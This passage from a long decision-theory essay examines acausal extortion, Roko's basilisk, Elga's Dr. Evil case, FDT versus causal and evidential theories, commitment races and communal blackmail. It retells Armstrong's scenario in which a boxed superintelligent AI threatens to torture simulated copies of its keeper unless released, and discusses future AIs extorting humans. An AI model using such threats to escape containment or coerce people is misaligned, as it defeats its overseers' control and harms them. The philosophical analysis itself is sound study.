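Suppose she gives the threat a 0.1% chance of being real, and is certain that a real threatener would punish 50 particular refusers and that nobody else would. Then she should also give their punishment a 0.1% chance. Inferring this from the threat gives her no new evidence, so her estimate that the threat is real should stay at 0.1%. If she learned from some other source that the punishment had happened, her estimate would rise to 100%. Imagining the punishments in more detail, or picturing 50,000 victims instead of 50, shouldn't change her estimate either.

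Recalling the inferred punishments adds no new evidence, but a target could easily count them as a fresh signal each time they came to mind. If she raised her odds by half on each occasion, she would go from 0.1% to 5.5% after ten occasions, as if she had met ten people with separate evidence. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* describes people caught in loops of anxiety who find each new explanation insufficient and keep searching for gaps. Such a person may well feel that the case is getting stronger when she has only gone over it again.

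Even a reliable report of real punishments would need interpretation. If the threatener had punished 50 of the 400 refusers, the average refuser's risk would be 12.5%, well over the threshold for complying as long as compliers were safe. But by Yudkowsky's argument, the threatener would have a motive to punish only people who had modelled it in great detail. If the 50 were the only refusers who had done so, a target who had only read a few articles would belong with the other 350, none of whom was punished.

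### If the punished are copies of the target

The number of victims could bear directly on a target's own risk in one case, where the victims are simulated copies of her and she could be one of them.

Stuart Armstrong devised the best-known example, which the blog Slate Star Codex retells as "simulation capture". You have built a superintelligent AI and locked it in a box, where it can only compute and talk to you. It tells you that it is simulating a million conscious copies of you and will torture them unless you let it out. You reply that you don't care about copies. The AI answers that it created them five minutes ago and that all of them are having this same conversation. Since there are a million simulated versions of you and one real one, you have reason to doubt that you are the real one.

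In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that a threat of this kind can succeed. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages. The message says that the Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, the Force will torture him. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should now consider himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender.

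To defend the equal split, Elga imagines that researchers copy a man called Al while he sleeps and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the copying. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%, and he should stay at 10% if he learns that he is the original. Now suppose he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he should still say 10%, because he would have the same evidence if the researchers had used the coin to decide which of the two to wake, and then waking up would give him no evidence about the coin.

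These answers fit together only if Al thinks he is equally likely to be either man. If he were 80% sure he was the original, for example, the odd piece of news would raise his estimate for heads to about 31%. Elga acknowledges that the step about the odd piece of news is the controversial one.

If *N* copies certainly exist and share the target's present experience, the equal split gives her a chance of *N*/(*N* + 1) of being one of them. That is 50% with one copy and 99.9999% with a million. In the numerical example, even one copy would make refusing far worse than complying, with an expected loss of 50 against a certain loss of 5. She could reach this conclusion without an unusual decision theory, because a copy that complies causes the threatener to spare it. The conclusion would hold even if the copies made their decisions long ago. In another of Elga's cases, a man wakes twice during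 the night and can't tell which awakening he is having. Similarly, the target might be living through a copy's moment of choice even if, by some outside calendar, that copy has already been punished.

But the target of an acausal threat has no message from a source that never lies, as Dr. Evil does, so she first has to estimate how likely it is that the copies exist. Suppose she puts this at 8%. With one copy, her chance of being it is 4%, and she should refuse. With nine copies, her chance of being one is 7.2%, and she should comply. So the number of copies can change her decision if she already takes the possibility of copies fairly seriously. If she thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that any exist, her chance of being one can't exceed 0.1%, even if there would be a trillion of them.

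This calculation assumes that she shouldn't raise the 0.1% just because the story contains so many copies. Elga's principle gives her no reason to, because it applies only to people in the same possible world. He rejects as absurd a stronger principle that would require you to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person. The self-indication assumption, which some philosophers accept, does favour hypotheses on which more observers share your situation. Under that rule, a million copies would raise the 0.1% to 99.9%. But she could reach the same figure for any story with enough copies, including one where the copies suffer for complying.

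Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, rejects even the equal split between people in the same world, objecting that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A person betting on a fair coin faces a risk, because she knows the chances. But someone who has no idea which of two people she is may have no basis for any particular figure, including 50%. The objection is reasonable, but it wouldn't much reassure a target who was sure that a copy existed. She would need grounds for putting her chance of being the copy below 5%, and having no basis for any figure doesn't give her those grounds.

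She has better grounds for doubting that the copies exist. A boxed AI can say that it is running a million simulations without running any, and the person outside can't check. If she refuses, it gains nothing by torturing the copies. The threatener's preference for bluffing therefore applies both to making the copies and to punishing them. The copies would also have to share her present experience. An AI working from old records might be able to create only the roughly average human minds that Horosphere mentions, and a target who remembers her own childhood in detail can tell that she isn't one of those.

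### Rival threateners with opposite demands

Elga was uneasy that his conclusion might make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. With 300 of these, plus the Force's one duplicate and the original, his chance of being the Force's duplicate falls to 1 in 302, and he should hold out. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions.

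Acausal threats face the same difficulty even when no copies are involved. If one possible AI would punish people for not helping to create it, another might punish them for helping its rival. A third might object to extortion and punish anyone who gives in to it. The target can't negotiate with any of them, and she doesn't know which will exist.

People have long made the same objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. His critics answered that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish the belief he recommended. The academic article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* draws the parallel with the basilisk in its title and treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion.

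Horosphere thinks the parallel fails because the probabilities need not cancel out. Pascal's gods could be anything, whereas the basilisk would be an AI that people built, perhaps within a few decades. Almost any such AI would have some reason to want to exist, so people could easily guess that it would demand help in creating it. An AI that punished people for obeying the basilisk would be stranger and presumably less likely. Horosphere also expects that rival AIs capable of acausal reasoning could use it to cooperate instead of issuing contradictory threats.

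Nothing guarantees an exact balance, but a target can refuse without one. A rival that might punish compliers weakens the threat just as a threatener that punishes some of them by mistake would. If her risk of punishment is 8% from refusing and 4% from complying, the four-point difference is still below the five-point threshold.

This defence gets weaker as the punishment gets worse. If punishment meant a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 100, she should comply for any reduction in risk above 0.0005 percentage points. An estimate of 0.1% would be far more than enough, even without a crowd to persuade her. Her choice would then depend on which of the opposing risks was larger. If she put the risk from refusing at 0.10% and the risk from complying at 0.09%, she should comply, but if she put the risk from complying at 0.11%, she should refuse. Probably no one can estimate the behaviour of AIs that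 don't exist yet to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

Complying could also backfire in more ways than Horosphere's comparison suggests. A rival needs only goals that the basilisk's arrival would frustrate and a reason to discourage people from bringing that about, even if it isn't the basilisk's mirror image. A rival could also undermine the threat without punishing anyone. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably cancel out whatever people had done in response to real blackmail, so that blackmailers had nothing to gain. And if rival AIs cooperated, they might agree not to extort anyone. Critch expects distant superintelligences to form something like a society with shared norms. Horosphere worries that those norms might not protect beings as simple as humans, which is possible, but it is another guess about minds nobody has observed.

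Far more people have heard of Roko's basilisk than of any rival threatener, but its fame among people in 2026 has little bearing on what kind of AI anyone eventually builds, so it is a poor guide to which threatener to obey. In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which yields a return, and each person has at most one tip, which may be worthless. An option that someone has already picked looks better than the untried options beside it because she may have had a good tip, so later people may copy her even when she was wrong. Targets who must guess which of countless possible AIs to appease could settle on the famous one in much the same way.

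Even direct evidence of punishment would be hard to interpret if rival superintelligences might punish people for obeying the basilisk. Suppose a target learned that a superintelligence was making 50 people suffer because of how they had responded to an acausal threat. Unless she also knew whether they had obeyed or refused the basilisk, she could not tell whether the news was a reason to refuse or to obey.

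## What decision theories say about a threat already made

Decision theorists disagree about whether a target should give in, even when she is certain that someone is threatening her. Their disagreement is easiest to follow with one blackmailer, one target and a letter that has already arrived.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called Mechanical Blackmail, which they take from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Her predictions are always right. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter.

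A causal decision theorist who receives the letter pays. The program is already running, so she can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. An evidential decision theorist pays too because, given that the letter has come, learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused. The blackmailer sends letters to both because she can foresee that they will pay.

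Someone following FDT refuses to pay, even after receiving the letter. If her decision procedure leads her to pay on reading such a letter, the blackmailer will have foreseen this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer will have foreseen that and left the program alone, and she loses nothing.

If the blackmailer is never wrong, nobody who reasons this way ever receives the letter. The target therefore has to imagine a world in which the letter in front of her was never sent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is odd, but they think causal decision theorists do something just as odd. A causal decision theorist who considers refusing imagines a world in which a perfect predictor has made a mistake.

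This blackmailer is unusually easy to deter. She gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so she should run the program only if she is at least 99.9% sure of payment. The threatener in the numerical example gains 10 from a complier and loses only 2 by punishing a refuser. Even if it always punishes refusers, it gains on average from any target who is more than about 17% likely to comply, so a target with a 20% chance of complying would deter the blackmailer but not the threatener.

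### When refusing stops being the better policy

A less accurate blackmailer will sometimes send letters to people who would refuse. Let *e* be the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while a refuser gets it with probability *e* and then loses $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if *e* is below 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which a refuser loses $900 on average. Someone following FDT still refuses, although she can tell from the letter that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing at 0.011% would cost only $110 on average.

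In general, *e* must be smaller than the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment. In the numerical example, this limit is 5/100, or 5%, if the threatener threatens only a target it expects to comply.

| Chance of wrongly threatening a refuser | Refuser's average loss in Mechanical Blackmail (a payer loses $1,000) | Refuser's average loss in the numerical example (a complier loses 5) |
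|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | 0.01 |
| 0.09% | $900 | 0.09 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | 0.11 |
| 1% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $50,000 | 5 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 10 |

So FDT sometimes recommends giving in. If there is a 0.2% chance that the blackmailer sends letters to everyone without predicting anything, refusing costs $2,000 on average, and someone following FDT pays. A worse punishment also makes her easier to threaten, because refusing is then the better policy only if *e* is lower.

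An FDT agent's verdict also depends on what the threatener uses its prediction for. In Mechanical Blackmail, the prediction determines whether the threat is made. But a threatener might have decided to threaten everyone and then punish those it predicts will refuse. The FDT agent then complies, because a procedure that refuses loses 100 and one that complies loses 5. The same reasoning leads her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist refuses, since the prediction has already settled whether she is punished. This version becomes more relevant when there are many targets, because each person's likely response has less influence on whether the threatener makes the threat.

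### Paying for good news

EDT and FDT recommend different actions in a case called XOR Blackmail. A target has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

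An evidential decision theorist pays. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she has them, so paying is far better news. A causal decision theorist refuses, because the house is already either infested or not, and paying won't change that.

Someone following FDT also refuses, but she decides by comparing policies. Suppose her house has a 10% chance of termites whichever policy she follows. If her policy is to pay, she receives a letter whenever the house has no termites, which is 90% of the time, and pays the predictor $900 on average. If her policy is to refuse, she receives a letter only when the house has termites, and pays him nothing.

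A target of an acausal threat could make the evidential decision theorist's mistake if she believed that the threatener had already chosen its victims. Suppose it chose them from childhood records, and its list includes 20% of the people who later refuse and 2% of those who later comply. If being punished means a loss of 100 and complying a loss of 5, then under EDT refusing has an expected loss of 20 and complying one of 7, so she complies. Under both CDT and FDT she refuses, because the list was based on her childhood and not on her reasoning, so complying would lose her 5 without making punishment any less likely. If the threatener had instead made the list by modelling how she would reason about the threat, she would comply under FDT.

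An evidential decision theorist may not have to comply in the childhood case. If an anxious upbringing leads people to comply, and she already knows how anxious she is, complying may give her no further evidence about whether she is on the list. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it can't help her in XOR Blackmail, where the letter makes her choice evidence about the termites however well she knows herself.

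### The letter has already arrived

Many philosophers find FDT's advice in Mechanical Blackmail absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz considers a case where you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he thinks you should obviously pay. Perhaps people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but you are being blackmailed, and avoiding that is no longer one of your options. He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable though not infallible, and that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would protect neither you nor anyone else from future blackmail.

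If a million people who pay and a million who refuse all face the blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate, the payers lose $1 billion in total. Of the refusers, 900 receive letters and lose $900 million in total, so the refusers do better as a group. Yet each of those 900 could have saved $999,000 by paying, without harming the other 999,100 refusers. For each of the 900, the only argument for refusing is that it was the better policy before the blackmailer made a mistake about her.

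Whether refusers "do better" therefore depends on the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares give refusers credit for the threats they never receive. Schwarz prefers to compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it, and by this test the payer does better. He concedes he can't prove his test is the right one. He also describes a man who knows having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so by FDT he should have them. A causal decision theorist in his place stays childless and has a better life.

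A commenter on Schwarz's post objected in 2022 that someone following FDT will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. This narrows Schwarz's objection to FDT. If ruin means losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. But Schwarz replied that a blackmailer this accurate is possible, and that FDT's advice would still be wrong in that case.

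His objection has less force against acausal threats, because the target receives no message. A refuser who gets a letter knows that refusing has failed to protect her, whereas the target of an acausal threat has only inferred that someone may be threatening her. The threatener may already have given up on people who reason as she does, so she is closer to someone choosing a policy before any letter arrives. Hearing that other people have complied doesn't change this, because their compliance doesn't show that she has been threatened.

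Some defenders of FDT argue that even a letter doesn't show that the threat is real. In a reply that a reader quoted to Schwarz, the LessWrong user dxu suggests that the person reading the letter could be a hypothetical version of the target, whose choice determines whether the real target gets blackmailed. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. But if the blackmailer predicts people by running conscious simulations of them, the target can't be so sure, and refusing can make sense even to a causal decision theorist. Whether it does depends partly on how confident she is that she will refuse. If she is certain that she would, and the simulations are perfect, only a simulated version of her would ever see the letter, and her refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the real her alone. If she expects to pay, she might be either the simulation or the real target, and refusing could cost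 her $1,000,000.

### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a starker example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor left a note saying that she put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

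Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. Someone following FDT takes the left box despite the bomb, because if her procedure chose that box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most.

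In a reply to MacAskill, the decision theorist Abram Demski defends the choice on updateless grounds. He argues that anyone who describes a decision problem should also explain how people come to face it, and that a policy should be judged by its results across every situation that process could produce. Nearly everyone whose policy is to take the left box finds it empty and saves $100. If burning to death counts as a loss of $10 million, their average loss is a minute fraction of a cent. But if the predictor were wrong once in 10,000 times, the average loss would be $1,000, and paying the $100 would be better.

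MacAskill objects that judging choices by one's earlier beliefs can't be right in general. Someone who expected to like avocado sandwiches more than hummus ones, but prefers hummus after trying both, should choose hummus. Demski agrees, and explains that an updateless agent would have adopted a policy of eating whichever she turned out to like. She ignores evidence only when someone else's behaviour depends on how she would respond to it. This answers the sandwich example, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a person looking at a bomb should leave it alone.

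*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a July 2026 post, accepts that dying in this case looks irrational but argues that a person could have good reason to commit to it in advance. It adds that anyone who really faced such an improbable situation should question her assumptions, or even her sanity. A refuser who receives a letter should have similar doubts, because a supposedly near-perfect blackmailer has mispredicted her, which is strong evidence that he isn't nearly perfect. If she is updateless, however, she can give this suspicion only the weight it would have had before the letter came.

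### How the threatener makes its prediction

MacAskill also doubts that FDT gives clear advice in the cases that are supposed to support it. A predictor who knew only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two could do better than chance without running anything like your decision procedure. FDT would then treat the prediction as merely correlated with your choice.

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, makes a similar point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He describes two predictors who always make the same predictions, one by looking for a gene and the other by running a simulation. It seems you should treat them alike, but FDT implies that you shouldn't. In Mechanical Blackmail, someone following FDT would pay a blackmailer who relied on the gene and refuse one who relied on the simulation, even if both sent letters to the same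 people.

An August 2025 post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, defends FDT by assuming that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. It argues that, given this assumption, the agent must take one box in Newcomb's problem. The critics deny that the assumption has a clear meaning. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one shows it. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators perform the same calculation. Otherwise, they perform different ones. He thinks no further fact determines which calculation the foreign one is performing.

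Schwarz also makes a related objection, that FDT requires people to suppose a decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so this is like supposing that a sum came out differently, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what depends on a given procedure.

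These difficulties matter less if the threatener runs an exact copy of the target, since the copy and the target would then make the same choice on any reasonable view of what counts as the same procedure. But an AI working from old records might only be able to estimate how people of the target's age, nationality and temperament usually respond. In that case, even a follower of FDT should think about the threat much as a causal decision theorist would.

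### Whether it is too late to precommit

Some of the readers Horosphere addresses fear that they have missed their chance to commit to refusing. In Mechanical Blackmail, a causal decision theorist can miss it. Before the blackmailer makes a prediction, the target would spend up to $1,000 on a device that made it impossible for her to pay the blackmailer. If the blackmailer had the 0.09% error rate, the target would spend at most $100, the average amount the device would save her. Once the letter has arrived, she would no longer want the device, because it would only force her to lose $1,000,000.

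A target who accepts causal decision theory may have a reason to make a vow today if the threatener is an AI that doesn't exist yet, because the vow could still influence it. She has no such reason if the threatener is in another universe, or if it will know her only from what she has already done.

Someone following FDT doesn't need an earlier vow. The blackmailer tried to predict what she would decide on reading the letter, and she is now making that decision. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, such agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act." This holds even if she first hears of the theory an hour after the letter arrives, because an accurate prediction of her final decision would have taken that into account.

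Some philosophers describe this as controlling the past without causing it. What the blackmailer predicted yesterday depends on how the target's reasoning turns out, though her decision doesn't change the past or send a signal back to the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no stranger than ordinary choice in a deterministic world, where a causal decision theorist can take only one action but still decides by imagining that she might take others.

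She has this kind of control only over predictions that follow her reasoning to its end. If the threatener modelled her as she was ten years ago and went no further, it ran a procedure that she no longer uses. Refusing today would then have no bearing on what it predicted, and she would have changed her mind too late. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats this worry as negligible, because nobody has been predicting people precisely enough to tell the difference. If so, it is also doubtful that anyone has been predicting them precisely enough to threaten them acausally.

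### Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Almost everyone agrees that it would be good to be a person who refuses in Mechanical Blackmail. They disagree about whether it is therefore rational to refuse once the letter has come, which is a version of an older dispute between the philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He was mainly concerned with keeping agreements, but Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal.

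Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it was rational to become disposed to do it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Parfit concludes that taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. MacAskill makes a similar point about blackmail. He thinks we can use causal decision theory to judge what sort of person to be as well as what to do, and that the right sort of person will sometimes do the wrong thing.

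Gauthier later qualified his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), arguing that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Refusing after receiving a letter fails this test, because the refuser loses $1,000,000 and would have lost only $1,000 if she had been disposed to pay. Gauthier's later view therefore supports paying once the blackmailer has made a mistake, even though refusing was the better policy.

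The dispute matters in practice for a target who can't take a drug. If she agrees with Parfit and remains free to reconsider, she will see that paying is rational when the letter comes, and an accurate blackmailer will predict this. Her resolution protects her only if something stops her from abandoning it. For followers of FDT, the belief that refusing is rational can do this. Schwarz suggests giving her a strong sense of pride instead, so that even a causal decision theorist would refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, she would have to value not giving in at more than $999,000. In the numerical example, a value of more than 95 would be enough even if refusing made punishment certain and complying removed the risk.

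### Which standpoint an updateless agent should take

An updateless agent judges her policies from a standpoint that leaves out some of what she now knows, but it is far from obvious which standpoint she should use. She could use the beliefs she held just before she heard of the threat, the beliefs she held when she was ten, or those of an imaginary person who knows nothing about the world. These standpoints can lead to different choices even when she has no doubt about her present situation.

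Suppose only one of two possible AIs will ever exist. The first punishes a person if she refuses to help it. The second works out what she would have done if the first had existed, and punishes her if she would have complied. She now learns for certain that the first is the real one, so she loses 5 if she complies and 100 if she refuses.

From a standpoint at which the two AIs seemed equally likely, complying has an expected loss of 52.5 and refusing has one of 50. She should therefore refuse, even though refusing protects her only from an AI that she now knows will never exist. If the first AI had seemed 60% likely then, the expected losses would be 43 for complying and 60 for refusing, so she should comply. Complying becomes the better policy when that probability is above about 51%. Her choice therefore depends on a probability that she has since discarded, and the theory doesn't specify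 which earlier probability to use.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski says that updateless choice is clearly optimal for a single player, judged by that player's starting beliefs. He adds that this doesn't settle cases with several players or where the player is uncertain about logic itself. Acausal threats have both features, because they involve at least two agents and each is unsure where the other's reasoning leads.

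### Commitment races

The threatener can also commit, by resolving to punish every refusal whatever it predicts. It then does best if the target takes account of this and gives in, just as a target who resolves to refuse whatever happens does best if the threatener takes account of that and gives up. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) argues that agents who choose only by consequences are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried about their reputation. The target and the threatener therefore each have a reason to commit first.

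In the numerical example, a threatener that learns in time that the target has committed to refusing leaves her alone, and both end up with 0. If the threatener has committed and the target hasn't, she loses 5 and it gains 10. If both have committed without knowing of the other's commitment, she loses 100 and it loses 2. So committing to refuse is worthwhile for her if there is less than a 5% chance that the threatener has committed to punishing her regardless. Committing to punish is worthwhile for the threatener if she is more than 17% likely to give in.

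Someone following FDT complies with a threatener that would threaten her whatever she did, so a threatener might try to beat her by ignoring its predictions of her response. But if it chose to ignore them because it expected her to comply, its choice depended on her response, and she has her usual reason to refuse. The threatener could then commit to ignoring that reasoning too, so neither can settle the matter just by thinking one step further.

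For Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on the order in which they learn about each other's commitments while still making up their own minds, not on the dates. So an AI built decades from now could commit before a person living today, if she works out what it would do before deciding how to respond. Studying the threatener closely could therefore put her at a disadvantage, unless she had already decided to refuse.

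Deciding early has its own dangers. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, possibly before one knows enough to make them well. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into an all-out war. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches conflict between AI systems, still had this worry in 2026. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* says that credible commitments could help AIs cooperate, but could also lock them into incompatible demands.

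*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* nevertheless urges readers to commit as soon as possible to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. Kokotajlo made a similar resolution when he first learned about updateless choice, and by 2019 he was glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. A target might do better to commit only to refusing acausal threats. That commitment would cover fewer situations she hasn't thought about, and she would have less to regret if she turned out to be wrong about updateless choice in general.

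### The verdicts compared

In the last case in this table, the threatener has decided to threaten everybody and has already used predictions of who will refuse to decide whom to punish. Both blackmailers and the threatener predict accurately enough for their predictions to matter.

| Theory | Mechanical Blackmail, after the letter | XOR Blackmail, after the letter | Punishment already settled by prediction | What the verdicts assume |
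|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Only what the target can still cause should count |
| CDT with an earlier binding vow | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | The vow came before the prediction and influenced it |
| EDT | Pay | Pay | Comply | Every correlation that remains after reading the letter should count |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | The prediction depends on the target's own decision procedure |
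| Updateless choice | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | There is a suitable earlier standpoint, from which these policies look best |

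## Punishing refusers to influence everyone else

A threatener that can accurately predict responses has no reason to threaten a single target who will refuse. If it has a thousand targets, it may have a reason to threaten even those who will refuse, because a policy of punishing every refuser can lead others to comply. A refuser may then be punished to influence other people, and her commitment to refusing won't protect her.

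### The one-sixth threshold

Let *q* be the share of targets who will comply if the threatener adopts a policy of punishing every refuser. In the numerical example, the threatener gains 10 from each complier and loses 2 on each refuser, so it comes out ahead if 10*q* is greater than 2(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above one sixth. With 1,000 targets, it needs at least 167 compliers, since it would lose 8 in total with 166 and gain 4 with 167.

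When one person refuses, the threatener loses 12, the 10 she would have paid plus the 2 it spends on punishing her. If 300 targets, including her, would comply, the policy earns 1,600. Her refusal reduces this to 1,588, so the threatener still goes ahead. She can change its decision only if exactly 166 others would comply.

A target who cares about the others might still refuse because of the small chance that her refusal would stop the threatener from adopting the policy. With 167 compliers and 833 punished refusers, the targets lose 84,135 between them. If her refusal prevented the policy, they would lose nothing, assuming that compliers lose nothing unless it is adopted. Suppose she thinks every number of compliers among the other 999 is equally likely. Her 0.1% chance of preventing the policy is then worth about 84 to the group. But there is an 83.3% chance that at least 167 others will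 comply, in which case she loses an extra 95 by refusing, for an average loss of about 79. So a perfectly impartial target should refuse, though only just, and a selfish one should comply. If she were fairly sure that about 300 others would comply, her chance of preventing the policy would be negligible and even an impartial target should comply.

These figures take the threatener's existence for granted, although in Roko's story the compliers help to bring it about.

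### People who decide as you do

A target who follows FDT may not have to think of herself as one refuser among 1,000, because she is in effect choosing for every target who reasons as she does. Suppose 300 targets are on course to comply, and 200 of them, counting her, will all decide the same way. If those 200 refuse, only 100 compliers remain. The policy would then lose the threatener 800, so it makes no threat and punishes nobody. If the group deciding the same way has only ten members, counting her, and they refuse, 290 compliers remain and the policy still earns 1,480. The threatener goes ahead, and each of the ten loses 100 by refusing, instead of the 5 she would have lost by complying.

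To stop the threat, a correlated group has to be large enough to bring the number of compliers down to 166.

| Targets on course to comply | Smallest group that can stop the threat by refusing together | Group as a share of those compliers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34 | 17% |
| 300 | 134 | 45% |
| 600 | 434 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 834 | 83% |

Refusing is less promising when more people comply, unless those people reason alike. A group of 600 who all decide the same way can stop the threat by refusing, but a group of 300 who comply for unrelated reasons can't.

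The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If each of the other 199 has an 80% chance of refusing when she does, about 160 of the group will refuse and about 140 compliers will remain, too few for the threatener to go ahead. At 60%, about 180 will remain, which is enough.

If she cares only about herself, though, she has to be very confident that her group is large enough. If *s* is the probability that it is, she loses 100(1 − *s*) on average by refusing and 5 by complying, so she should refuse only if *s* is above 95%. An impartial target needs much less confidence. If a group of 200 refuses, it saves the targets 71,500 in total, whereas a group of ten that refuses in vain loses an extra 950. She should therefore refuse if she thinks the chance that she belongs to the larger group is more than about 1.3%.

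*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) makes a similar case for voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but a person following functional decision theory imagines that like-minded voters will stay at home if she does. But voting takes only an hour or so, and she might lose far more by refusing an acausal threat.

The argument for joint refusal also assumes that the threatener can accurately predict the number of compliers. If there is more than a 5% chance that it will overestimate this number and punish refusers anyway, selfish members of the group of 200 are better off complying.

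The threatener must also be unable or unwilling to spare individual refusers. If it could tell in advance who would refuse, and the 300 compliers would pay regardless, it could earn 3,000 by sparing the other 700, compared with 1,600 by punishing them. A target could then protect herself by being someone who refuses, as in Mechanical Blackmail, however many others complied.

### When part of the crowd has already complied

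Suppose the target learns that 250 of the 300 have already paid. They can no longer refuse along with her, so it is hard to see how her refusal could be part of a joint one. If she updates on this news, she treats the 250 payments as fixed. Even if the remaining 50 all refused with her, the threatener would still have far more compliers than it needs. She should therefore comply, provided that complying would protect her.

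The early compliers may have used the same decision procedure as a later target and still reached a different answer, because they had different information. The first of them had no earlier compliers to observe. Topper's simulations contain a related difficulty. His FDT agents all share a procedure, but he assumes that their choices match only when they have received the same signal about an opponent. He would have preferred to match agents who hold the same beliefs. A target who sees 250 compliers has different information from the first person to comply, so she can refuse without implying that the first person also refused.

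An updateless agent doesn't automatically ignore the 250 either. Suppose that before hearing about them, she was 99% sure that the group of 200 would decide as she did, and thought there was a 1% chance that they would comply whatever she chose. If she refused regardless of later news, she would lose 1 on average. She would do better to refuse unless she learns that 250 others have already complied. If the group decides as she does, the 250 never comply and she loses nothing. If the group complies regardless, she hears the news, complies and loses 5, so her average loss is only 0.05.

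That exception is dangerous if the threatener can spread false reports. If the whole group complies on hearing that 250 people have complied, a false report can cause the compliance it describes. If the chance of a false report is above about 19%, the updateless agent does better to refuse whatever she hears. So she has a reason to disregard a crowd if someone might fake one to influence her, but being updateless is not in itself a reason.

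A target may infer that many others have complied without receiving any report, true or false, that they did. She is then guessing how people who understand the threat respond to it. Because she is one of those people, her own refusal would be some evidence against her guess.

### Armstrong's argument about communal blackmail

In his 2014 post *Blackmail, continued*, Stuart Armstrong argued that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in. He compared the situation to American prosecutors threatening defendants with enormous sentences so that they will plead guilty to a lesser charge without a trial. For the threat to work, prosecutors occasionally have to take someone who refuses to court and obtain the enormous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that they will never plead guilty is therefore not safe, because prosecutors may choose to make an example of them.

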